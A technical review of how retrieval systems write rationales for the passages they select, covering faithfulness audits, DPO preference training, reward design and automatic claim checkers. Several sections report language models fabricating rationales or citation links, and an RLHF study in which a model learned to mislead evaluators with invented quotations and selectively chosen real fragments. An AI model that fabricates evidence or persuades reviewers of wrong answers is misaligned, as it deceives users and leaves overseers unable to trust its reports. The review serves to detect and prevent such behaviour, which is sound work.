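None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's increase on RAGTruth, and it was not significant under two alternative ways of measuring the effect. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so a large improvement is unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed one of 2 or 3 points.

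Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to rewards that do not depend on which passage a sentence cites, so a wrong citation does not lower the agent's reward. METEORA's preference training similarly does not account for whether a rationale is false. Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the probe to the reward, which would be a form of consistency training.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because, unlike the base model, the agents had also had further training on retrieval data. Their developers had trained them to search repeatedly, but in this test they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the agents' rates come from somewhat different questions than the base model's.

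All four models have about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The outcome measured is also only a citation, and a model could cite the right clause while misdescribing it in a written rationale. These rates therefore don't estimate how often a selector's written reasons are false.

### Supplying the fact a model said was missing

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested written reasons more directly. A model read a question and short profiles of several candidates, then chose one. It also named a candidate it had ruled out and said what was missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence containing the missing kind of fact and asked again.

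In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose *Nootrukku Nooru*, and its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010, and the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. The date was false, but that didn't matter for the test because the model's stated reason was that the information was missing.

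The model could switch like this because any new sentence draws attention to a profile. For comparison, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and also tried both sentences in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. In the film example, the choice changed only when the relevant sentence was added to the rejected candidate's profile.

For each comparison of two edits, the table shows the number of questions on which only the first edit led the model to choose the edited candidate, then the number on which only the second did. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second. The p-values are corrected for the twelve comparisons, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

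| Comparison | First edit only | Second edit only | Odds ratio | Corrected p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing fact vs. irrelevant sentence, rejected candidate, four options | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.021 |
| The same with three other models | 10 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| The same with the original models and six options | 32 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.15 |
| Missing fact vs. irrelevant sentence, unmentioned candidate, four options | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
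| The same with six options | 22 | 5 | 4.40 | 0.017 |
| Irrelevant sentence in rejected vs. unmentioned candidate's profile, six options | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

The first row suggests that the stated reason sometimes mattered. But it covers about 380 questions, and the two edits had the same result on more than 90% of them. The effect wasn't significant with three other models or with six options. Rastogi had designed the experiment mainly to detect the effect in the fourth row, which wasn't significant either. The significant result in the fifth row depends on one model, Mistral-7B.

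The last row shows the strongest result, which is unrelated to the stated reason. The same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had ignored. Perhaps the rejected candidate was the runner-up, so a smaller change was enough to get it chosen. A selector might also switch between two closely ranked clauses after almost any edit, so an auditor should make the control edit in the same chunk.

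Even the result in the first row could have other explanations. The relevant sentences fitted the profiles more fluently than the irrelevant ones, and the effect weakened when Rastogi compared pairs of similar fluency. Rastogi concludes that it's still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

A simpler check found that about 32% of the specific rejections faulted a profile for lacking a fact that it contained. These reasons are plausible but false, though they are for rejecting a candidate, not for selecting one. In a pilot, asking for a reason also raised the share of answers that contained such a rejection from 21% to 73%, while accuracy stayed at 68%. A developer who asks for rationales may therefore get many more reasons without more accurate choices.

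Rastogi also found a serious error in the software that recorded the answers. In 17.1% of the responses where the error could be checked, the recorded choice was the option the model had just rejected. Without the correction, six comparisons would have been significant instead of four.

### How explanations can still help predict behavior

Mayne, Kang and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (February 2026) seems to point the other way. They report that models' explanations help others predict what those models will do. They gave 18 models short profiles and asked for yes-or-no judgments with explanations, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar profile, with at most two features changed, both with and without seeing the explanation. The study used 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets.

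Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and A is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, for example, the explanation has added 0.09 of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also found that explanations improved predictions, both by human readers and by language models. Explanations written after the answer helped the language models predict about as well as step-by-step reasoning did.

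This is compatible with the failures above, because an explanation can help with prediction without being true of the passage it describes. For example, the rationale "This clause limits liability to $1 million" is false of the insurance clause, but it might lead a reader to predict that the selector will also choose other clauses with large dollar amounts. If the selector does, the fabricated rationale has helped with prediction.

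An explanation can also help without revealing much about the model that wrote it. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They take this drop as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it could have come from a sensible account of why anyone might give that answer.

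The NSG is also an average, so individual explanations can be bad even when the average shows a gain. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a vehicle continue straight and kill four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. An auditor of a legal or medical system has to worry about such cases even if explanations help overall.

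The benefit may also depend on the task. The profiles list a few clearly labeled features, but the causes of a model's behavior in ordinary use can be harder to guess. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) investigated unexpected behavior on real user prompts by editing the prompts and sampling new responses. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

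They then trained models on thousands of these investigations to explain their own behavior. The explanations helped weaker models predict the results of new edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. In a separate test, a model trained to predict its own behavior did no better than a different model trained on the same data. This conflicts with the self-knowledge advantage that Mayne and colleagues report, but the two groups used different tasks and methods, so the disagreement is unresolved.

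### A test procedure for a selector

The procedure below combines human marking with controlled edits, adapting the experiments above to a selector that writes rationales. It is untested as a whole.

1. Collect a few hundred questions from real use, including some that the system answered correctly. Save the retrieved chunks, the selected chunks, the rationales and the exact prompts. Run each question again without changes to see how often the selection varies by itself. If it varies much, sample each version repeatedly, as Karvonen and colleagues did with 30 responses per prompt.

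2. Ask people who know the subject to mark the relevant passages before they see any rationales. Include irrelevant chunks that the retriever ranked highly, and have two people mark part of the sample independently to measure their agreement.

3. Show the reviewers the rationales and have them check each claim against the chunk and, where necessary, the rest of the document. Report the share of false rationales separately for relevant and irrelevant chunks. The share for irrelevant chunks is the most direct measure of rationale fabrication.

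4. Change the feature that the rationale mentions. If it says that a clause was selected for its dollar amount, remove the amount. As a control, make an equally large edit elsewhere in the same clause and leave the amount alone. Suppose the selector drops 50 of 200 clauses after the first edit and 16 of 200 after the control. The attributable rate is then 25% − 8% = 17 percentage points.

5. If the system uses the rationale to select chunks, change the rationale and leave the chunks alone. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a similar test, which edits a model's rubric or checklist and checks whether its decision follows. For example, replace "Caps are stated in the insurance section" with "Caps are never stated in the insurance section". If the system still returns the insurance clause, the instruction's meaning probably had little effect on the choice. Use a paraphrase with the same meaning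 as the control.

6. Read every output in which the selection changed, and a random sample of the rest, to confirm that the software recorded the choices correctly. Report each rate with its sample size and a confidence interval. With 371 sentences, Khan and Bhuyan's estimate of 14.0% had a 95% interval from 10.4% to 17.8%, so a much smaller audit could miss all but large effects.

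## Building preference data that do not reward fluency

A developer whose audit finds false rationales may want to retrain the model on preference pairs. The model can learn any trait that tends to distinguish the preferred outputs, whether that is truth, length or a confident tone. METEORA's labels do not depend on whether a rationale is true, so its training can favor a false rationale over a true one.

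### The DPO loss, term by term

Each DPO pair consists of a question q, a preferred rationale r_w and a rejected rationale r_l (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). DPO builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward, and that the probability of preferring one output to another is σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the first output's reward minus the second's. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

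Older methods fit a separate model to predict the rewards. They then train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, summarize how DPO avoids the separate model. It treats the change in an output's probability since the start of training as a measure of the output's reward. Putting that measure into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

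L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(r_w | q) / π_ref(r_w | q)] − β log[π_θ(r_l | q) / π_ref(r_l | q)] )

Here π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the preferred rationale more probable, and the second is positive if it has made the rejected rationale more probable. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, which widens the gap between the two logarithms.

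At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training then makes the preferred rationale 7.4 times as probable and the rejected one a twentieth as probable, the logarithms become about 2 and −3. With β at 0.05, the value Saxena and colleagues used, the scaled difference is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, and the loss falls to 0.576.

The constant β controls how far the model moves from its copy. For σ to reach 0.9, the two logarithms must differ by about 44 when β is 0.05, but only by about 4.4 when β is 0.5. A small β therefore allows large changes in what the model writes.

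The loss is computed only from the probabilities of the two rationales and the label that marks one as preferred, so it doesn't depend on whether either rationale is true. If a developer wants the model to learn truthfulness, the labels have to reflect it.

### How METEORA labels its pairs

Saxena and colleagues labeled their pairs automatically, using the evidence that experts had marked in the datasets. They treated rationales that led to this evidence as preferred and the others as rejected, so they did not need people to compare rationales.

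The rule can label a false rationale as preferred. For example, a contract might say, "Supplier's liability shall not exceed the fees paid, regardless of any insurance it carries." The false rationale "The supplier's liability is capped at its insurance cover" shares so many words with this clause that an encoder will probably match the two. The encoder may match the true rationale, "The cap depends on what the customer has paid," to the contract's payment schedule instead. The rule then labels the false rationale as preferred, and DPO makes rationales like it more probable.

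This label is reasonable if the rationale is used only for search, because the false rationale did lead to the clause. It is a bad label if users will also read the rationale as a reason.

A third rationale might read, "The supplier's liability is capped at the fees paid." It is true and would also lead to the right clause, so the rule would mark it as preferred too. Because the rule always pairs a rationale that led to the right chunk with one that didn't, this rationale would never be compared with the false one about insurance cover. As a result, none of METEORA's pairs contrasts a true rationale with a false one for the same chunk.

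Two other choices had the same weakness. In the 2025 preprint, Saxena and colleagues say they optimized rationale quality using cosine similarity to the evidence, but the false rationale would also score well on that measure. They also chose the final version of the model by its reward on preferred rationales in the validation data. In common DPO software, this reward rises when the model assigns those rationales higher probability, including any false ones.

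### A reward for convincing rationales

The appendix to the METEORA paper describes an ideal reward for choosing chunk e and writing rationale r:

reward = α · relevance(e, q) + γ · quality(r, q, e)

Saxena and colleagues use a reward formula that adds a score for the chunk's relevance to a score for the rationale's quality, which measures how well the rationale explains why the chunk is relevant. They want relevant evidence with "convincing rationales" to receive the highest rewards. But because the formula adds the two scores and the weights α and γ are both positive, a high quality score can make up for a low relevance score.

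The table shows three invented cases with both weights set to 1. In the last column, quality counts only if the rationale is consistent with the chunk.

| Case | Relevance | Quality | Sum | Sum if quality requires consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant chunk, polished false rationale | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Relevant chunk, clumsy true rationale | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Relevant chunk, polished false rationale | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

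The irrelevant chunk beats the relevant chunk with the true rationale by 0.1. This looks like a small lead, but Saxena and colleagues' formula for the ideal trained model magnifies it:

π*(e, r | q) ∝ π_ref(e, r | q) · exp(reward / β)

At β = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^2, or about 7.4. Suppose the starting model was four times as likely to produce the relevant chunk with its true rationale as the irrelevant chunk with its false one. Counting only these two outcomes, the ideal trained model would produce the irrelevant chunk with its false rationale 65% of the time. At β = 0.5, the same lead would multiply the odds by only 1.2. These figures assume an ideal model with unlimited data, and real training would fall short of them.

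If quality requires consistency, the irrelevant chunk falls to 0.2 and the relevant chunk with the true rationale stays at 1.0. The ideal model would then almost never produce the false rationale for the irrelevant chunk.

Raising α can rank the relevant chunk above the irrelevant one, but it cannot change the order of two rationales about the same chunk. With α at 2, the irrelevant chunk scores 1.3 and the relevant chunk with the true rationale scores 1.8. Two rationales about the same chunk have equal relevance scores, which cancel out, so the polished false rationale in the bottom row leads the clumsy true one by 0.7 whatever the value of α. Only the consistency condition reverses that order, giving the false rationale 0.8 and the true one 1.0.

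Saxena and colleagues could reply that a false rationale explains nothing, so it doesn't deserve 0.9 for quality. That is fair if whoever scores quality has checked the rationale against the chunk, but otherwise they can only judge how good it sounds.

### What METEORA's own pairs rule out

A stronger objection to the example of the irrelevant chunk comes from the training algorithm in the appendix. In every pair, the preferred side has a relevant chunk with a rationale explaining its relevance, and the rejected side has an irrelevant chunk with a rationale "attempting to explain" its relevance. No pair would therefore favor the irrelevant chunk, however polished its rationale.

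The pairs may also encourage truthfulness indirectly. If one model writes both the preferred and the rejected rationales, they should be about equally fluent. The rejected ones should also be false more often, because it is hard to argue honestly for an irrelevant chunk. The additive formula therefore describes METEORA's labels poorly, and they fit a reward for relevance alone.

The remaining risk is mostly in rationales for relevant chunks, because the preference pairs do not reward accurate descriptions of those chunks. The loss in the appendix also treats the choice of chunk and the rationale together. Their joint log probability is the sum of a term for the chunk and a term for the rationale, so training can lower the loss by making the relevant chunk more probable without improving the rationales.

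The algorithm also takes a relevant chunk from the evidence for every question, so the training data never include a case where the right output is that no chunk is relevant. If a contract has no liability cap, a model trained this way may produce a rationale for the insurance clause because it was never trained to decline.

Saxena and colleagues' proof that training leads to the ideal model assumes that the preference data reflect the ideal reward. A developer who notices that METEORA's labels ignore truth might ask people or a judge to rate the rationales. The additive formula would then fairly describe the training, but quality would depend on whatever impresses the raters.

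### Human and model preferences for citations

The most closely related evidence on what impresses raters comes from research on citations. A citation, like a selection rationale, implies that a source supports a claim, and a rater can accept it without opening the source.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025. Visitors to a website asked their own questions, read answers from two anonymous search models and voted for the answer they preferred. For about 800 conversations, a language model split the answers into claims and read the cited pages. It labeled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

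In a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, the number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient, 0.27. Each one-unit increase in the normalized difference between two answers in either count multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.34 and 1.31, respectively. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Miroyan and colleagues found that models had sometimes invented a connection between an irrelevant source and the claim, much as a fabricated rationale does.

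These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other merits. Votes also partly reflect taste. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users on 68% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Still, users showed little sign of distinguishing supporting citations from irrelevant ones, so training on their votes would probably reward both.

Researchers with access to the sources were more discerning. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two collections of answers to scientific questions. The larger, SciArena, had 12,249 usable comparisons, with votes from 102 researchers. Four language models judged the same comparisons, with access to the answers and their citations but not to the sources.

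Hou and colleagues then estimated how each feature of an answer was associated with winning, holding the other features constant. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. Diversity is highest when an answer spreads its citations evenly over many sources. For example, four citations score 2 if each is to a different source and 0 if all are to the same one. Unique content is material that the other answer lacks. Results marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

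| Rater | Diversity of sources | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +5.2 | +1.4 (n.s.) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | +6.2 | −0.4 (n.s.) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0 (n.s.) | +9.2 |

The researchers preferred answers with fewer citations, while the users in Search Arena preferred more. The two results may be compatible. Researchers probably read citations differently from the general public, and Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which Miroyan and colleagues did not.

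Three of the four judges strongly favored longer answers, a preference the researchers didn't share. The exception was Skywork, the only judge trained specifically to compare outputs, but it penalized extra citations far more heavily than the researchers did. Telling the judges to ignore length changed at most 3% of each judge's verdicts.

In the smaller collection, ResearchQA, some answers had numbered citations with no matching entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these visible mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points with human raters, but none of the judges showed a comparable penalty. Human raters here also strongly preferred longer answers, by 21.4 points, so the indifference to length among human raters in SciArena may not hold for other groups or tasks. ResearchQA is weaker evidence than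 SciArena because it has only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models.

Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference lists in ResearchQA and asked the judges again. Wrong years and scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose the damaged answer. Swapping the web addresses, so that references led to the wrong sources, reduced that likelihood by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two judges. The judges could see a scrambled title but could not check where a link led. Similarly, a judge that rates selection rationales without seeing the chunks could notice an odd sentence but not a false description of a chunk.

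### When human approval becomes the reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains a model on human approval. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to earn high scores from a reward model that imitates human ratings. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. For each question, the model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice.

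They tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare general chatbot answers. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them.

| Reward model | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
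| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

After the training, the evaluators approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the first reward model, the evaluators' error rate rose by much more than their approval rate, which implies that they also rejected more of the correct answers. They used the full three minutes before and after the training, so they weren't trying less hard.

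The model also invented evidence before RLHF, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After RLHF, it was more persuasive. In one case, the question was what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money, and supported it with invented quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. In other cases, the model picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, or built a consistent argument around a subtle error about cause and effect.

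Real fragments are especially relevant to evidence selection because a model can quote a document accurately and still be wrong about what the text shows. A reader who checks the quotation will find it in the document, just as a reader who checks the invented insurance clause will find the $1 million.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more correct and misled evaluators far less often when wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward largely caused the misleading answers, and that better labels could help.

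The experiment studied arguments for answers rather than rationales for selecting evidence, and it used a small, dated model and a training method other than DPO. It doesn't show how often preference training would produce false selection rationales today, but it shows that people can reward false evidence even with the source in front of them.

### A check that a false rationale can pass

Automatic checks remove the need for human raters, but a weak check can miss nearly everything. In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) trained a model on rationales written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave Llama each question with the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and asked it to identify the useful documents and explain how they lead to that answer.

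Wei and colleagues checked whether the rationales agreed with the correct answers by testing whether each one contained the answer as a string of text. On average, 98% did, which is unsurprising because the answer was in the prompt. They describe the result as a sanity check, and their printed algorithm has no step that removes failing rationales.

Even as a filter, the check would be a poor test of truth. If the correct answer is "the fees paid", the false rationale "The insurance clause caps liability at the fees paid" passes. A true rationale that uses the phrase "the amount the customer has paid" fails because the wording differs.

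The 98% also covers only questions for which at least one retrieved document contained the answer. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the five datasets, only 40.7% of questions met this condition. The remaining questions are the riskiest, because a model that has to explain how documents lead to an answer they don't contain may well invent a connection.

A developer who tracks only accuracy could also easily miss that the training rationales have no basis in the documents. In one variant, the model wrote its rationales without seeing any documents, so it could describe the documents correctly only by luck. When the model was fine-tuned on these rationales, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 64.5% on PopQA and from 47.6% to 45.2% on ASQA. When Wei and colleagues instead put the rationales in the prompt as examples, accuracy fell by 0.4 points at most.

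### Pairs in which only the truth differs

A better pair would have the same chunk on both sides, with a true rationale on one and a false rationale of similar length and style on the other. Relevance and polish would then be equal, so the model would learn mainly from the difference in truth. None of the studies above trained a model on such pairs, so what follows is a proposal, except for the parts marked as tested.

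The simplest way to make a false rationale is to change one fact in a true one, such as an amount, a party or the link between two clauses. The developer then knows the label without asking raters which version they prefer, though someone still has to check the supposedly true version against the chunk. For pairs that need human judgment, Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters clear instructions about citations, along with tools that show the relevant source passages. They also suggest giving model judges access to the sources. These ideas would also apply to rationales, with the chunk as the source.

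False versions made by changing one fact may sound less likely than the true ones or mention insurance more often, and the model could learn to avoid those signs without reading the chunk. The developer can prevent this by using each sentence as the preferred output in one pair and the rejected output in another. In the invented pairs below, the question is how the contract deals with financial risk, so both clauses are relevant.

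| Chunk in the prompt | Preferred rationale | Rejected rationale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Each party shall maintain insurance of at least $1 million." | "This clause requires insurance of $1 million." | "This clause limits liability to $1 million." |
| "Neither party's liability shall exceed $1 million." | "This clause limits liability to $1 million." | "This clause requires insurance of $1 million." |

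A model that ignores the chunk cannot do well on both pairs. If it raises the probability of the sentence about insurance, it lowers the loss on the first pair but raises it on the second by at least as much. Its best average loss is 0.693, the same as before training. To test a whole dataset, the developer can train a copy of the model with the chunks hidden. If the copy's loss on new pairs falls clearly below 0.693, the labels can be predicted from the wording alone.

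Matching length matters especially for DPO, because earlier research cited by Just and colleagues found that DPO can exploit response length to increase its reward. Matching style is harder, but one option is to have the same model rewrite both versions, then check that the rewriting hasn't changed which one is true.

The data also need questions that the retrieved chunks can't answer. If the question is about a liability cap and only the insurance clause was retrieved, the preferred output should be "no relevant chunk" and the rejected output should be "This clause limits liability to $1 million." The developer should balance these pairs with others in which a relevant chunk was retrieved and "no relevant chunk" is the rejected output. Otherwise the model can lower its loss by always answering "no relevant chunk."

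Some of the false rationales should come from the system's own mistakes, such as those found in an audit, because edited examples may not be enough. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on the misleading programs that their own RLHF training had produced. A model trained only on edited rationales might likewise learn to avoid the edits while still writing the false rationales it already tends to produce.

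Closely matched pairs have a cost, because DPO can learn poorly from responses that are hard to tell apart, according to other research that Just and colleagues cite. Their own method might help. It adds a written reason to each pair, explaining why one response is better, and trains the model to produce that reason as well as the preference. With the reason written as s, the loss for a pair becomes:

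L_new = L − λ log π_θ(s | q, r_w preferred to r_l)

The weight λ sets how much the reason counts. For the first pair in the table, the reason could be, "The clause sets a minimum for insurance and does not mention liability."

Just and colleagues tested this method on general preference data, with reasons written by language models. It needed as little as a third of the data that ordinary DPO did, and it reduced both the bias toward long answers and fabrication. When the reasons mentioned conciseness, the model's answers became much shorter, so the content of the reasons seems to matter. The method hasn't been tested on selection rationales, where a developer would also have to check the reasons because a model can fabricate those too.

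Pairs like the ones in the table suit a model that reads the chunk before writing, but not METEORA's deployed generator, which never sees the chunks. For that generator, a developer could prefer instructions that make no claim about the document. They would choose "Check whether the insurance section states a cap" over "Caps are stated in the insurance section", even if both found the same clause. The first is just as useful for search, and a user who later sees it beside the insurance clause is less likely to mistake it for a fact about the contract.

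To test whether the new pairs work, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one on pairs labeled by METEORA's rule and the other on the same number of contrasting pairs. Reviewers who don't know which copy wrote which rationale would check both sets against contracts that neither copy saw in training. The developer would need to compare the copies on recall and wrongful declines as well as the share of false rationales, since a model that rarely offers a chunk will also rarely give a false reason for one.

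## Checking a rationale against the retrieved text

Lawyers can check a few hundred rationales for an audit, but a system in daily use may write thousands, so software has to do most of the checking. A model asked only whether a rationale is good could reward fluent writing. A safer method is to break the rationale into small claims and look for words in the chunk that support each one.

### One claim at a time

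Suppose the user again asks, "Is there a cap on liability?", and the system selects the clause "Each party shall maintain insurance of at least $1 million." This time it writes, "This clause requires each party to carry up to $1 million of insurance and caps liability at that amount, so it answers the question." A person or a model could check this invented rationale in five steps:

1. Split the rationale into single claims.
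2. Separate the claims about the chunk from the claims about its bearing on the question.
3. For each claim about the chunk, copy out the words that come closest to supporting it.
4. Label each of these claims "supported", "contradicted" or "not mentioned".
5. Judge separately whether the chunk helps to answer the question.

| Claim | Subject | Closest words in the chunk | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
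| Each party must carry insurance | The chunk | "Each party shall maintain insurance" | Supported |
| The required amount is up to $1 million | The chunk | "at least $1 million" | Contradicted |
| The clause caps liability at $1 million | The chunk | None | Not mentioned |
| The clause answers the question | Its bearing on the question | None | Chunk is irrelevant |

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses three similar labels to check scientific claims. It prompts the model to watch for numbers, units, conditions and qualifiers such as "greater than". The same instruction suits contracts, where "up to" and "at least" set opposite limits.

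Many checkers merge the last two labels into "unsupported", but the difference affects what to do next. If the chunk doesn't mention a claim, the checker should look up definitions and cross-references before rejecting it.

A strict checker passes a rationale only if every claim in it has support, which is the rule in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). The more claims a true rationale contains, the more likely the checker is to reject it by mistake. If a checker correctly passes 90% of true claims and its errors are independent, it will pass only about 66% of rationales made up of four true claims.

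Splitting may not make the verdicts more accurate either. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) split the claims in a benchmark before checking them, and the average scores of ten checkers changed by at most half a point. For short rationales, splitting mainly helps a reviewer see which claim failed.

Step 5 is necessary because a rationale can pass the consistency check even when the chunk is irrelevant. The rationale "This clause requires each party to carry at least $1 million of insurance" is true, but the clause doesn't answer the question. Although the rationale makes no claim about liability, a user who reads it under the heading "Why this passage was selected" will assume the clause bears on the question. The checker should therefore test relevance even when the rationale doesn't claim the chunk is relevant.

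### Choosing a checker

Embedding similarity, which METEORA uses to pair rationales with chunks, is the check that takes the least compute. It can help find the sentence a claim is about, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

An entailment classifier predicts whether one text implies another. Si and colleagues note that such classifiers perform poorly on fine-grained errors and on the variety of errors that language models make. Dedicated detectors such as MiniCheck are trained on documents paired with supported and unsupported claims. The last option is to use a general language model as a judge, with a prompt that describes the task.

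Researchers often compare these checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims paired with documents. The benchmark tests factual consistency, which LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes as whether the document logically supports the claim. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

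In mid-November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the same score for their commercial system, which gives each claim to two or three models and counts evidence against the claim only when two models agree. They also tested the models separately. Models A and B are decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Model C is a general language model, which they tested on about a tenth of the claims.

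| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Model A | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Model B | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| Model C (sample) | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Small differences between the top scores mean little, since the 95% interval for GauntletScore alone is about two points wide. The kind of error matters more. Model A missed a third of the unsupported claims, while model C missed a fifth but rejected more of the supported claims.

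*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found a similar difference on 495 claims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a decision model called Jev had almost equal balanced accuracy, at 73.8% and 73.3%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra. Checking 1,000 claims cost $8.93 with Astra and about five cents with Jev.

Sending only Jev's low-confidence cases to Astra cut the cost to $2.92, but the combination still accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims. Sending the same share of cases at random worked about as well, so Jev's confidence was a poor predictor of its mistakes.

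GauntletScore was also less accurate on longer documents, scoring 81.0% on those of under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more. On news summaries that were mostly right, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while model A caught 21. Reading one sentence at a time helped because the error was often a single wrong detail. A subtle false rationale, such as "The required insurance is the liability cap", may be just as hard to catch because it is also partly right.

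Tests on artificial errors can make a hallucination detector look much better than it is. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), every detector had an F1 above 0.8 on a benchmark of artificial errors, and one reached 0.996, but all scored below 0.7 on natural errors from RAG systems.

Training a detector on similar errors can help. *SIRIN* (2026) tested detectors on question answering in RAGTruth, a collection of RAG outputs in which people had marked the errors. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random bad answer as more suspect than a random good one. A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 76.1% with only a prompt and 93.5% after further training, while two smaller classifiers scored 80% to 82%.

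Other detectors use the internal activity of the model that wrote the text. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace how much each part of an answer depended on the documents and how much on the model's own earlier words. This requires access to the model's weights. Part of an answer can also depend on a document and still be false. For example, the false liability cap of $1 million probably depends heavily on the insurance clause, where the number comes from. Hu and colleagues therefore also train a classifier to compare each part of the answer with the text it depended on.

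None of these benchmarks contains selection rationales. *Mycelium* (2026) warns that researchers often train and test "hallucination detectors" on substantially different problems, so a developer should test any checker on labeled rationales from the system in use.

### How FaithLens learns to explain a verdict

FaithLens, released in December 2025, returns a verdict on whether a claim is faithful to a document, along with an explanation. Si and colleagues call a claim "faithful" if a reader would agree that it is true according to the document. They started with public pairs of documents and claims that already had correct labels. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, generated its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each pair.

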